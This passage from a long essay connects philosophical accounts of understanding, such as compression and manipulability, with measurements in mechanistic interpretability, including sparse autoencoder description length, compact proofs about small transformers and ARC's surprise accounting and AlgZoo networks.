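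Woodward's questions also deal with two cases that caused trouble for the compression account. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow, and not the reverse, because intervening on the shadow doesn't change the pole. Wilkenfeld's daughter, who knows only that he was late because his meeting ran long, can tell that he would have been home earlier if it had ended on time. Her understanding is slight because she can answer few such questions.

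People usually need to answer questions about several connected variables. Stephen Grimm suggests that someone who understands a system has a mental map of what depends on what. One such map, drawn by Alison Gopnik and colleagues and reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the arrows Z → S, Y → S, S → R, S → X, Y → X and X → W. A person who can read this map knows that changing Z may change every other variable except Y. She also knows that if someone holds X fixed, a change in S can still affect R but not W. Grimm calls such maps "mobile" because using one means tracing how a change in one variable affects others.

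How far understanding transfers depends on the range of conditions under which its answers stay correct. A spring might stretch by one centimetre for each newton of pull, up to 20 newtons, and then lose its shape. Someone who knows this rule and its limit can answer questions about pulls that nobody has tried on that spring. To answer questions about a different spring, she needs to know how the stretch depends on the material and thickness of the wire.

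Knowing how something responds to interventions is different from being able to manipulate it mentally, and people can have either ability without the other. A technician with a printed table of a machine's responses to every setting can look up any response, but he can't adapt the table to a machine with an extra part. A logician can adapt a proof, even though numbers and proofs have no causes and nobody can intervene on whether 7 is prime. An account of understanding based on Woodward's questions is therefore incomplete, but it may be enough for physical systems, including computers that run neural networks.

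### Changing the thing itself

Control is the ability to bring about intended changes in a thing. It is close to what Stuart calls pragmatic understanding in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science*. He distinguishes pragmatic understanding from grasping an explanation and from grasping how the elements of a subject are related. Stuart thinks it takes skill, whereas several other philosophers identify it with having certain abilities. Someone with 20/20 vision can see more than someone with 20/30 vision but doesn't understand more as a result. A doctor who can spot a tumour in an X-ray does understand something, because she learned to do it through deliberate practice and has some control over how she does it.

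Skills can also transfer. Someone who learns the guitar can already play the bass guitar, the banjo and the ukulele to some extent. Stuart counts a skill as better developed if it still works when the environment changes. He also cites a four-year study of ecologists, who often developed skills before anyone had spelled out the corresponding methods. People can thus control something before they have a theory of it, and some philosophers think that people can learn how a thing's parts are connected by handling it.

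#### The driver

A woman who has driven for thirty years can steer her car and control its speed in rain and heavy traffic without any idea of how the engine works. If control were enough for understanding, she would understand the car about as well as anyone does, but most people would say she doesn't.

One reply is that the driver has more than control, since she can answer questions about interventions on the pedals and the wheel, though few about anything else. Søndergaard describes a person who assumes that their car won't start because it has run out of petrol. They fill the tank, but the car still won't start because the battery is flat. A mechanic could have suggested other causes and ways to test for them. On this reply, the driver understands the car a little, and the mechanic understands it much better because he can answer questions about many more of its parts.

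Transfer alone doesn't distinguish the driver's skill from the mechanic's knowledge. The driver can drive a car of another make, even if its engine is quite different, because manufacturers put the same controls in nearly the same places. Her skill transfers to other cars with those controls, and the mechanic's knowledge transfers to other engines, so anyone who uses transfer as a test of understanding has to say which new cases matter.

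Søndergaard would say that this depends on our interests. In his example, a man whose computer is broken thinks Ned, a technician, understands computers better than Ted, who writes software. The next day he needs an app and says no one understands computers better than Ted. Søndergaard argues that the relevant interests are those of whoever is assessing the claim, which allows people to take back what they said when their interests change. But this account is too permissive in the driver's case. Even someone who only wants a taxi would normally say that she can drive the car, not that she understands it. It is more natural to follow Stuart and say that she understands how to drive.

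#### The astronomer

An astronomer can explain why a star shines and work out how long it will last, even though she can't move it or change its mass, so understanding doesn't require control. Wilkenfeld wrote in 2013 that someone who understands a thing would be able to manipulate it "in the absence of interfering factors". A star's size and distance count as interfering factors only on a very loose reading of that phrase. His formal definition avoids the problem because it requires useful inferences *or* manipulations, and the astronomer can make the inferences.

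She also knows what some interventions would do. Woodward requires only that an intervention make sense, even if nobody could carry it out, so "What if this star had ten times the mass?" is a legitimate question, and she knows that the star would burn out much sooner. But she can't easily check the answer. The heavy stars she sees are all fairly young, because heavy stars don't last long, so a difference between them and light stars might come from mass or from age. An experimenter who could change only the mass would see the effect directly, but she has to rely on physics that other people have tested in laboratories.

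### False theories that work

For centuries many people believed that malaria came from foul air, and some drained marshes to get rid of the disease. Draining could reduce malaria because the mosquitoes that carry its parasite breed in standing water. These people had control over the disease and correctly predicted what draining a marsh would do, but they were wrong about how malaria spreads. Philosophers disagree about whether a false theory like this gives its believers understanding.

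*Factivists* say that understanding requires truth, or at least that a more accurate representation gives better understanding. Søndergaard discusses a case from Grimm that seems to support them. Someone finds his refrigerator warm and its cord unplugged, and thinks he understands why it stopped working. In fact a short circuit broke it, and someone else unplugged it because they feared a fire. He seems not to understand why it stopped, and the obvious explanation is that his belief is false.

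*Manipulationists* deny that truth matters for its own sake. De Regt points out that economists learn about markets from models that falsely assume everyone is perfectly rational, and that Newton understood the tides with a theory that physicists have since replaced. Søndergaard argues that the quality of a person's understanding depends only on how well she can use her representation. He measures this in three ways. A representation is more *manageable* if it is easier to work with. A person is *reliable* at a type of task if she would succeed at it in a range of situations, including ones that don't arise. Her *scope* is the number of types of task at which she can succeed.

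He then tries to explain the factivists' examples without mentioning truth. The refrigerator's owner doesn't understand why it failed, because he would try to fix it by plugging it in again, and it still wouldn't work. In general, Søndergaard says, more accurate representations improve understanding when they make people more reliable across a wider range of tasks. The bad-air theory fits this well. A mosquito net lets air through, so someone who blamed the air would expect it to be useless, while someone who knew about mosquitoes would hang one over the bed.

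Søndergaard adds that accuracy by itself has little value. If his daughter is four, her age to the seventh power is 16,384, but knowing this doesn't help anyone understand her. Greater accuracy may even hinder understanding if it makes a representation too complicated to use. He concludes that accuracy has only instrumental value for understanding, and that an account with one basic value is simpler than one with two. The gain in simplicity is smaller than it looks, because people still have to decide how to weigh manageability, reliability and scope against one another.

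People can also succeed by accident. In one of Søndergaard's examples, a scientist called Cindy believes in fairies and makes careless mistakes whenever she applies her theory, but each mistake happens to lead to a discovery. He denies that belief in fairies gives her understanding, because her success has nothing to do with the content of her theory. This restriction is sensible, but it brings back some of the accuracy requirement he wanted to drop. The bad-air theory helped people because part of it was true: marshes do lead to malaria. If a person's success has to come from the content of her representation, it's hard to see how the representation could be wrong about everything that matters to the task.

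#### Ptolemy and Copernicus

The most troubling case for manipulationists is the change from Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy to Copernicus's Sun-centred astronomy. According to Wilkenfeld, the new model at first predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than the old one. Nobody could use either theory to move a planet. If understanding depends only on usefulness, Ptolemy's followers seem to have understood the motion of the planets better than Copernicus did, although he was right that the Earth and the other planets go round the Sun.

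De Regt and Victor Gijsbers qualify the history but accept the conclusion. Søndergaard doesn't find the conclusion outrageous either. He suggests that the new theory was a temporary setback in understanding, and that people credit Copernicus with more because they know what came later. To anyone who disagrees, he replies that accuracy counts because it tends to make people more capable later, as it did here, and that preferring accurate theories is a good general rule even if it sometimes fails.

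These two replies concede more than he admits. Copernicus couldn't do in 1543 what astronomers later did with his idea. If he still understood the planets better in 1543, his understanding didn't consist in his abilities at the time. The general rule explains why people habitually praise accuracy, but it doesn't settle whether one astronomer understood more than another. A manipulationist does better to accept that Ptolemy's followers understood more at first and argue that this is less strange than it sounds.

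### Accuracy and ability as separate dimensions

In 2017, Wilkenfeld used the astronomers to argue for a compromise. He proposed that people judge understanding along several independent dimensions, including at least accuracy and intelligibility. He used "intelligibility" more broadly than de Regt, to mean that someone's understanding enables her to do certain things or make good inferences. On this account, Copernicus's understanding was more accurate but less usable than that of Ptolemy's followers. How much weight each dimension deserves depends on the context. Someone hiring an engineer to build a bridge should care mainly about what the engineer can do, whereas someone commissioning a textbook of theoretical physics should care more about accuracy. Even so, an engineer who also had a more accurate picture of the underlying physics would have a better understanding.

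Wilkenfeld said that refuting him would require a clear case in which a gain on one dimension did not improve understanding at all, and that he knew of none. Søndergaard's fact about his daughter's age looks like such a case, because it adds a truth to his representation of her without improving his understanding. Wilkenfeld could answer that accuracy depends on how closely a representation resembles its object, not on how many truths it contains, but he admitted he had no account of what accuracy is.

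Wilkenfeld also argued that no test of practical success could replace accuracy. He imagined people who predict where Venus will appear by examining animal livers and are always right, purely by chance. De Regt and Gijsbers replied that anyone who acted on such a theory would keep making mistakes. Wilkenfeld answered that these actions might also succeed by chance. That is a good answer if success means only what actually happens, but Søndergaard also counts what would happen in other situations. If a theory would give the right answer under every possible intervention, its success is not due to chance.

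Hubert and Malfatti reach a similar compromise in *Towards Ideal Understanding*, which asks what it would take to understand a phenomenon as well as anyone could. They argue that such understanding requires both accuracy and intelligibility, along with sufficient truth, reasonable endorsement and fit. They don't require novel predictions. Søndergaard could accept some of this, because he claims only that accuracy has no independent value for people with limited minds.

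### How Wilkenfeld relates his two accounts

Wilkenfeld's 2019 compression account keeps both dimensions, since it requires the representation to be accurate and the person to be able to unpack it. But Wilkenfeld no longer thought that being able to correct or adapt a representation was necessary or sufficient for understanding.

To show that these abilities are not sufficient, Wilkenfeld imagines that he has memorised a proof and can correct his mistakes only by reproducing large parts of it by rote, a procedure that may be longer than the proof itself. To show that they are not necessary, he imagines that he has a compressed representation of the proof but is so careful that he never makes a mistake. He is also so convinced that classical logic is the one true logic that he would neither want to adapt the proof to another system nor be able to.

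Neither example is decisive. The man who learned the proof by rote can repair it but can't adapt it, and the 2013 account mentioned both abilities. The man in the other example never makes mistakes and doesn't want to change the proof, but he might still be able to. The example works only if he couldn't adapt the proof, which is hard to believe of someone who can rebuild it from its plan. If he can show that each of ten rules preserves truth, he can do the same for a system with nine of them by leaving out a step. At least for proofs, being able to unpack a compressed representation seems to bring some ability to adapt the proof.

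The compression and manipulability accounts differ more when the object being understood is a physical system. A short description of the system might not cover the effects of interventions, and someone might know many of those effects without having a short description that covers them all.

### Setting values inside a network

Researchers who have a network's weights are in a much better position than the astronomer. With a few lines of code, they can set any activation to any value, observe the effect, then restore the original value and try another. Unlike a living subject, the network doesn't heal, tire or remember the experiment, and each run usually takes very little compute.

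The interventions can also be as clean as Woodward requires. When a researcher sets the activation of one neuron, its usual causes no longer affect it, nothing earlier in the computation changes, and the new value can affect the output only through the later steps that use it. Clean interventions on features are harder. Suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) represents blue and the direction (1, 0) represents something else. Adding five units of blue adds (3, 4) to the activations, which also raises the other feature's score by 3. A researcher who sees the output change can't tell from this experiment alone which feature was responsible.

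Being able to control a network is weak evidence of understanding it, because networks are easy to change. A person who knows nothing about a model can often change its output by setting a neuron to 1,000. Getting a particular result is harder, but she can try different changes until one works, or have a program do the search. Training is such a search. It adjusts millions of weights at once to produce the behaviour developers want, and they don't need to know beforehand which weights will change or why the new values work.

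The manipulability account is demanding only if it requires people to predict the results of an intervention before running it. Anyone with the weights can run the experiment and see the result, so without this requirement, having a copy of the network would be enough to count as understanding it.

Researchers can't run every possible experiment in advance and keep a table of the results. In a network with 1,000 parts, they could ablate each part separately in 1,000 experiments and every pair in another 499,500. But there are about 10³⁰¹ possible combinations of parts, even for a single input and a single way of ablating them. Some parts can also compensate for the loss of others, so the effect of removing two together may be very different from the sum of their separate effects. To predict the effect of ablating an untested combination, a researcher needs a representation of how the parts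 depend on one another that she can mentally alter to match the planned change.

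## Measuring how short a faithful description of a network is

To turn the compression account into a measurement, researchers have to decide what a description must reproduce, how accurately, and in what language. The least demanding standard they have tried for neural networks requires a description to reproduce only the activations. Stricter standards require it to reproduce the weights, to shorten a proof that the network is accurate, or to leave nothing surprising about how accurate the network is.

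### Bits for the activations

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat a sparse autoencoder as a code for sending activations to a friend. The friend already has the dictionary. For each token, the sender says which entries are active and how strongly, and the friend adds them up to get back the activations, within an agreed tolerance. If L₀ of the D entries are active and each strength takes B bits, the message takes at most about

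L₀(B + log₂ D)

bits, because it takes log₂ D bits to pick out one entry from D.

One example is a sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. About 65 of its 25,000 entries are active for each token. Each active entry takes about 14.6 bits to identify and seven bits to give its strength, so the message takes 65 × (7 + 14.6) ≈ 1,405 bits per token. Sending the layer's 768 activations directly, at seven bits each, takes 5,376 bits. This comparison slightly overstates the autoencoder's advantage, because the autoencoder recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations.

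The friend also needs the dictionary, which contains 25,000 × 768 = 19.2 million numbers, or about 154 million bits at eight bits each. The code saves 3,971 bits per token, so the savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 39,000 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues leave the dictionary out of their comparison because its size stays fixed while the number of tokens grows.

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders to use as few dictionary entries as possible, but the sparsest dictionary doesn't give the shortest message. At the extreme, the dictionary would have one entry for every possible text, and only one would be active at a time. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the training texts are 128 tokens long, so naming one text takes about 1,999 bits. The paper puts this code at 13,993 bits per token, but it multiplies 1,999 by seven where the formula adds seven, so the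 correct figure is about 2,006. With that correction, the extreme code is shorter than sending the activations directly, but the ordinary autoencoder still gives the shortest message of the three. The extreme code would also need a lookup table with more than 10⁶⁰¹ entries, which is too many to store.

Sparsity and description length can also give different answers about whether to add a single entry. Suppose properties A and B each hold at 10% of tokens, independently. With one entry for each property, 0.2 entries are active on average. Adding a third entry that replaces the other two when both properties hold lowers the average to 0.19, which reduces a penalty on active entries. But if each entry has its own efficient code, the message grows from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. The third entry shortens the message only when A and B tend to occur together. If they do so at 8% of tokens, the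 message shrinks to 0.685 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest using message length to limit feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries replace one entry with many narrow ones, such as dozens for the letter P in different contexts.

These results depend on coding each entry separately. A code that took account of which entries occur together would need the same number of bits for either dictionary, because the active entries in one determine those in the other. The criterion is the shortest description that people can read in parts, so it excludes such codes. It requires "independent additivity", meaning that the explanation of several active features is the sum of the explanations of each. Without this property, a reader of a dictionary with 25,000 entries might have to consider over 312 million pairs.

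They tried it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using the images in place of a network's activations. They trained autoencoders of many sizes, compared those that reconstructed the images equally well, and rounded the strengths to about five bits. Entries in the widest dictionaries looked like whole digits copied from the collection, while those in the narrowest looked like small fragments or diffuse patterns. A dictionary of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its entries looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits. This is encouraging, although the judgement that strokes are the meaningful units is their own.

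### Components of the weights

A short code for the activations does not explain how the network computes them. In 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues proposed attribution-based parameter decomposition, which describes the weights instead. It writes the weights as a sum of components and trains them towards three goals: the components should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple.

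A low-rank matrix is simple in the sense that it can be described with few numbers. Describing a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of weights normally takes a million numbers. If the matrix has rank one, every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so 2,000 numbers are enough.

This shortens the explanation of what the network does with a particular input, but usually not the description of the whole network. If only five components of a table that size matter for the input, it takes about 50 bits to name them and 10,000 numbers to state them. Rebuilding the whole table exactly can take 1,000 rank-one components, which means two million numbers instead of one million. Someone who wants to understand everything the network can do still has to go through all the components.

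Later that year, Lucius Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey introduced stochastic parameter decomposition, a version that needs less compute. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, and a small additional network predicts how much each piece matters for a given input. Training then shrinks the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. Shrinking a piece that the network needs will probably change the output, so the requirement of faithfulness already includes interventions. Both methods recovered the right mechanisms in toy networks where the researchers already knew them. The original method took a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. Its successor could handle somewhat larger models, though still far smaller than the language models people use.

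### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

Researchers can also judge a description by what it lets them prove. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) sets out to prove statements of the form "this network's accuracy is at least b". A good description should make the proof shorter without making b much smaller than the true accuracy.

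The experiment used 151 small transformers trained to report the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks differed only in their random starting points. Each has one attention head, no MLPs and about 8,300 weights. On average, they are right on 99.92% of inputs.

The researchers studied one network closely and then confirmed the same mechanism in the others. The head gives more attention to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the input 10, 39, 35, 40, the head gives about 77% of its attention to 40, 22% to 39 and almost none to the rest, so the copied signal is strongest for 40. The order of the numbers hardly matters, since average accuracy barely changed when the researchers ablated the part of the attention calculation that depends on position.

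#### From brute force to a mechanism

The simplest proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the network. It quickly becomes infeasible for longer inputs, since each additional number multiplies the number of cases by 64.

A shorter proof uses the fact that the head averages what it copies. Gross and colleagues define a "pure" sequence as one that contains at most three different numbers, which are the largest, the last, and one other. They prove that if a network of this kind is right on all the pure sequences related to an input, it is also right on that input. They also assume the worst possible order of the numbers, so they don't need to check each order. The proof is called cubic because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes far fewer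 operations than brute force, but it counts an input as wrong whenever any related pure sequence might fail.

The shortest proofs don't even check every combination of three numbers. Since small numbers get very little attention, the researchers can group them and assume that the head copies the most harmful one. They can also replace the table of attention scores with a rank-one approximation in which only a number's size matters. This approximation is good because the table's largest component is about 620 times the size of the next.

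| Proof | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average | Free numbers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Quadratic in the attention part | 2²¹ (2 million) | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The last column gives what Gross and colleagues call unexplained dimensionality, the number of values someone would still have to measure to know the network's behaviour, assuming the interpretation behind the proof is right. A brute-force proof leaves 64 outputs to measure, one per possible answer, on each of 16.8 million inputs. Across their 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer values to measure. Some of this correlation is expected, because a proof that uses more structure has fewer cases to check.

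The description is still far from short. The last proof leaves about 4,096 free numbers, roughly half as many as the network has weights. The table that determines what the head copies also has 4,096 entries, in 64 rows and 64 columns, and the researchers say they couldn't find a way to bound its behaviour with little computation. The head can be described very briefly as "it copies what it attends to", but they had no short proof that the network's weights do this accurately enough.

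#### What makes a guarantee tighter

Better understanding can improve a guarantee without making the proof longer. Suppose a score is the sum of two terms that both depend on a switch. The terms are 0 and 10 when the switch is off, and 10 and 0 when it is on, so the sum is always 10. Someone who adds the worst value of each term can conclude only that the sum is at least 0. If they know how the second term depends on the switch, they can move that part into the first term before finding the worst case, and conclude that the sum is at least 10. The researchers used this method in the sub-cubic proof, where it raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same number of operations.

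The tightness of a guarantee also depends on how faithful the description is. Proofs that rely on the rank-one approximation gave tighter guarantees for networks whose attention tables were closer to it, even though the proofs were the same length. In the family of proofs where this trend was clearest, it accounted for about 41% of the variation. The team also tested the technique on another 604 models with inputs of other lengths.

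Gross and colleagues describe their evidence as preliminary. The networks are tiny, and the researchers learned nothing fundamentally new about them from the proofs. Ordinary interpretability methods had already revealed the mechanism, and the researchers used the proofs to test how much it explained.

#### Errors without structure

The greatest obstacle is the small errors that remain when a description leaves something out. A proof has to allow for the worst way they could combine. The sum of 10,000 errors of size 1 with random signs is typically around 100, but the worst case is 10,000. A proof can use the smaller figure only if it includes a reason why the errors don't all have the same sign.

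Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention table, which is the product of several smaller matrices. A rank-one approximation of the whole table has a small error. But when they approximated the matrices separately and assumed the errors would combine in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large to give a useful guarantee. They suspect that there is often no short, readable account of why errors in a network don't build up. If that is right, some important facts about large networks have no short proof, however well someone understands the mechanism.

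#### Proofs as a test of explanations

In Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi's account, mechanistic interpretability produces explanations that are about the network itself, refer to things that exist inside it, trace causes step by step, and could turn out to be false. Such an explanation can still be bad, so in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) they ask which virtues make one explanation better than another. They regard compact proofs as a way to test an explanation from any source, because a tighter bound reflects a more accurate explanation and a more efficient proof reflects a simpler one. Researchers have also written such proofs for networks that perform modular addition and group operations.

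The length of one of these proofs is roughly the number of operations it takes to check, so "simplicity" here is different from description length. Proof length includes the work of using a description, which the ordinary compression account leaves out, as in the case of Nicod's axiom.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work on compact proofs, thinks proof is too strict a standard for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* points out that it is often hard to prove that something has *no* structure. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is still the sensible estimate if you know of no pattern in them. ARC's "heuristic explanations" likewise treat the parts of a network as unrelated except where someone has pointed out a relation, and they can be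 revised if someone points out another.

*max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) gives an explanation of this kind for the network that finds the largest number. The explanation roughly follows the cubic proof, but it estimates the error terms instead of using worst-case values. Its estimates aren't guaranteed, but according to the Alignment Research Center, they come much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees do.

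ARC scores these explanations by adding two quantities, both measured in bits. The first is the surprise *of* the explanation, which counts the things that had to turn out a certain way for it to work. The second is the surprise that remains *given* the explanation, which is high if the behaviour would still be an unlikely coincidence. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and always outputs TRUE. Its top and bottom halves receive the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results.

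| What someone has noticed | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, each AND in one half corresponds to an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs has an even chance of giving TRUE, so 256 TRUEs amount to 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate with random inputs gives TRUE three times out of four, which reduces the surprise to 0.415 bits per input. The pattern of NOT gates barely lowers the total, but it leads to the full explanation, which is that the bottom half of the circuit always gives the opposite of the top half, so one of them must be TRUE.

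Surprise accounting resembles MDL, but its purpose is to explain why the circuit's particular arrangement of gates produces its outputs. If the data are the circuit's 256 outputs, MDL will select the model "always TRUE", which is extremely short and describes what the circuit does without mentioning the circuit itself. This difference matters when applying the compression account to networks, because a network's makers often already know what it does.

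ARC also uses the total to define full understanding. Training selects one network from the many that its designers could have ended up with, and ARC measures this selection in bits of "optimization". Researchers understand a network fully when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits used to select it, because they then have no reason to expect a better explanation. A full explanation can therefore be long. If a network has memorised a list of unrelated facts, the best explanation may be a lookup table. The table offers no compression, although there may be nothing further to find.

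### Networks that find the second-largest number

In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small networks for testing how well researchers can meet this standard. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and each performs a simple task. The best-studied ones find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

These are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and update a short list of activations, called the hidden state, after each number. For a sequence of n numbers, a network with d neurons in its hidden state has d weights for reading the input, d² for updating the state and nd for producing the output.

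| Neurons | Sequence length | Weights | Accuracy | Does ARC claim to understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | Wrong about once in 13,000 | Yes |
| 4 | 3 | 4 + 16 + 12 = 32 | 98.5% | "More-or-less" |
| 16 | 10 | 16 + 256 + 160 = 432 | 95.3% | No |

#### Ten weights

The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one. ARC wrote an ideal version of this network by hand, using only the weights +1 and −1. For any inputs x₀ and x₁, it outputs x₁ − x₀ for the first position and x₀ − x₁ for the second. For the inputs 3 and 1, the outputs are −2 and 2, so the network correctly picks the second position.

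The trained network is less tidy. Its inputs form a plane, which divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the second output minus the first equals a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the wedge. In four of the wedges, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is right. For example, if both inputs are positive and x₁ is larger, then a₁ > a₀ guarantees the right answer. In the other two wedges, a₀ and a₁ have to be almost equal, and ARC found that they agree to within about one part in 2¹¹. From this figure it calculated an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate it had measured.

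This explanation takes about 40 bits in total. Checking the signs of the ten weights and the rough size of four of them takes 14 bits, and comparing a₀ with a₁ in the four easy wedges takes another four. The near-equality in the remaining wedges is the most surprising part and takes 11 bits per wedge. After that, almost no surprise is left. ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimization that went into the network, and is "relatively comfortable" claiming full understanding. That claim is a judgement, since ARC didn't measure the optimization independently.

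#### Thirty-two weights and 432

Checking every wedge soon becomes impractical, because the number of wedges grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the network with 32 weights, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of cases. This produced an estimate of the network's accuracy about as good as random sampling with the same amount of computing. The researchers also learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time, which suggests that they understood the principle. They are less sure whether the explanation is as short as it could be.

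ARC has only partly explained the network with 432 weights, working out what five of its 16 neurons do. One keeps a running maximum of all the numbers before the last. Another measures how far the last number exceeds that maximum. Others compute the maximum with one particular number left out. For the sequence 1, 4, 2, leaving out the 4 lowers the maximum from 4 to 2, which is how a network could find the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand with 22 neurons and an accuracy of 99%.

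This doesn't explain the trained network, which has only 16 neurons. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, and ARC couldn't match them to neurons in its design. It also didn't work out how the errors in its approximations add up. ARC can describe a way to solve the task and point to a few neurons that seem to implement it, but it can't derive the network's 95.3% accuracy from the weights.

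Several readers took up the problem in the comments. Martin Keane noticed that after a large input, the pattern of which neurons are active becomes quite stable, so he could combine the later steps into one linear operation. He also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral and that its angle indicates a position in the sequence. This is progress, but ARC's standard requires researchers to deduce such patterns from the weights and use them to estimate the accuracy. Hilton (2026) still called ARC's models "uninterpreted" in a talk at the end of August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*.

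### Competing with random samples

ARC now focuses on a more practical target than full understanding. It asks whether an estimate derived from a network's weights can be as accurate as one from random samples, given the same amount of computing. For the network with 432 weights, running 10,000 random sequences typically estimates the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate has to be at least that accurate with the same amount of computing. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC tests the method on many variants of the network.

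The *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that this is always possible. Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, sets it out in *ARC progress update* (2025). Under the conjecture, every type of network has an estimator that matches the accuracy of random sampling for any choice of weights, if it is given a suitable explanation of those weights. The explanation can't be longer than the weights. The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which means roughly that it can't assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble those it has.

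An explanation could succeed trivially by stating the network's average output, which the estimator would then repeat. Neyman therefore requires good answers to a range of questions about the network, which are chosen at random after the explanation is fixed. An explanation that contained the answer to only one question would not be enough.

The potential benefit is greatest for rare events. Suppose a network does something dangerous only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The event then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, too low to expect to see it in any feasible number of samples. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each one's probability from a few million samples and multiply the results. *Low probability estimation*, a talk on this work, presents the principle as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability.

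The Alignment Research Center's clearest success so far is with untrained networks. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes an algorithm that predicts the average output of a network with random weights without running the network on any input. The algorithm tracks the approximate distribution of activations from layer to layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the operations. But a random network has no learned mechanism to describe, so these results show how well the default assumption of no structure works, not yet that researchers can find and use structure.

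For trained networks, ARC expects the algorithm to need additional "advice" about which patterns in the weights matter, possibly as a compressed description of the weights. It hasn't yet shown how to produce this advice. ARC and the company AIcrowd have organised a contest to improve the estimates for random networks. The organisers call the same task for trained networks "remarkably hard".

### Choosing a language and a computing budget

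All these measurements can be criticized for depending on the measurer's choices. A different code for the active entries would change which dictionary is shortest. In ARC's circuit, each matching pair of AND and OR gates counts as one bit because the designer had only two kinds of gate to choose from. If the designer could have used any of the 16 possible two-input gates, each match would count as four bits, and the seven pairs would take 28 bits instead of seven.

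Changing the description language provably adds at most a constant number of bits, but that constant could easily be larger than an entire 40-bit explanation. This is less of a problem when researchers only need comparisons, as they mostly do. Ayonrinde and colleagues measure all their dictionaries with the same code, and Gross and colleagues run all their proof strategies on the same networks. ARC's definition of full understanding also compares two totals, which tend to change together. For example, if there are more kinds of gate to choose from, it also takes more selection to end up with a circuit that always outputs TRUE. The choice of language still matters, but a ranking can be more trustworthy than the numbers it is based on.

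The objection about computing is more serious. AlphaZero, a network that learned board games by playing against itself, used no training data, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to regenerate all its weights. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* observes that this short program contains in principle everything there is to know about AlphaZero. If description length were all that mattered, the program would be an excellent explanation of the trained network. In practice, it doesn't explain how the network chooses a move, because the only way to use it is to repeat the entire training.

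A natural response is to limit how long the unpacking may take. ARC suggests a series of descriptions, starting with the short program and continuing with longer ones that take less and less time to run. Someone with a small computing budget would need one of the longer descriptions. ARC admits that these ideas are "half-baked" and that it has no fully worked-out example. Work on compact proofs addresses the problem more directly by counting operations, and the matching sampling principle does so by fixing the computing budget in advance. Repeating AlphaZero's training would take far too much computation to meet either standard.

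However, neither standard requires a person to be able to follow the description. Neyman expects that a full explanation of a network may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, and he intends an algorithm to use it. A researcher who used an estimator to get the probability of a catastrophe from such an explanation would have a very valuable number, but by Wilkenfeld's definition she would understand the network little better than his scientist with the button. ARC seems to accept this, since it calls its approach "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not "interpretability".

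## Testing understanding by intervening on a network

The manipulability account concerns what researchers can do with their knowledge of a network. They have ways to test four such abilities, listed here in rough order of difficulty: predicting the effect of an intervention, changing one behaviour without changing the others, applying an explanation to another network, and building a part that can replace the original.

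### Predicting the effect of an intervention

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, ask when a simple algorithm, made of concepts people can follow, is faithful to a network. In the theory of *causal abstraction*, the algorithm is faithful if it is an abstraction of the network, meaning that interventions on one match interventions on the other under some mapping between them.

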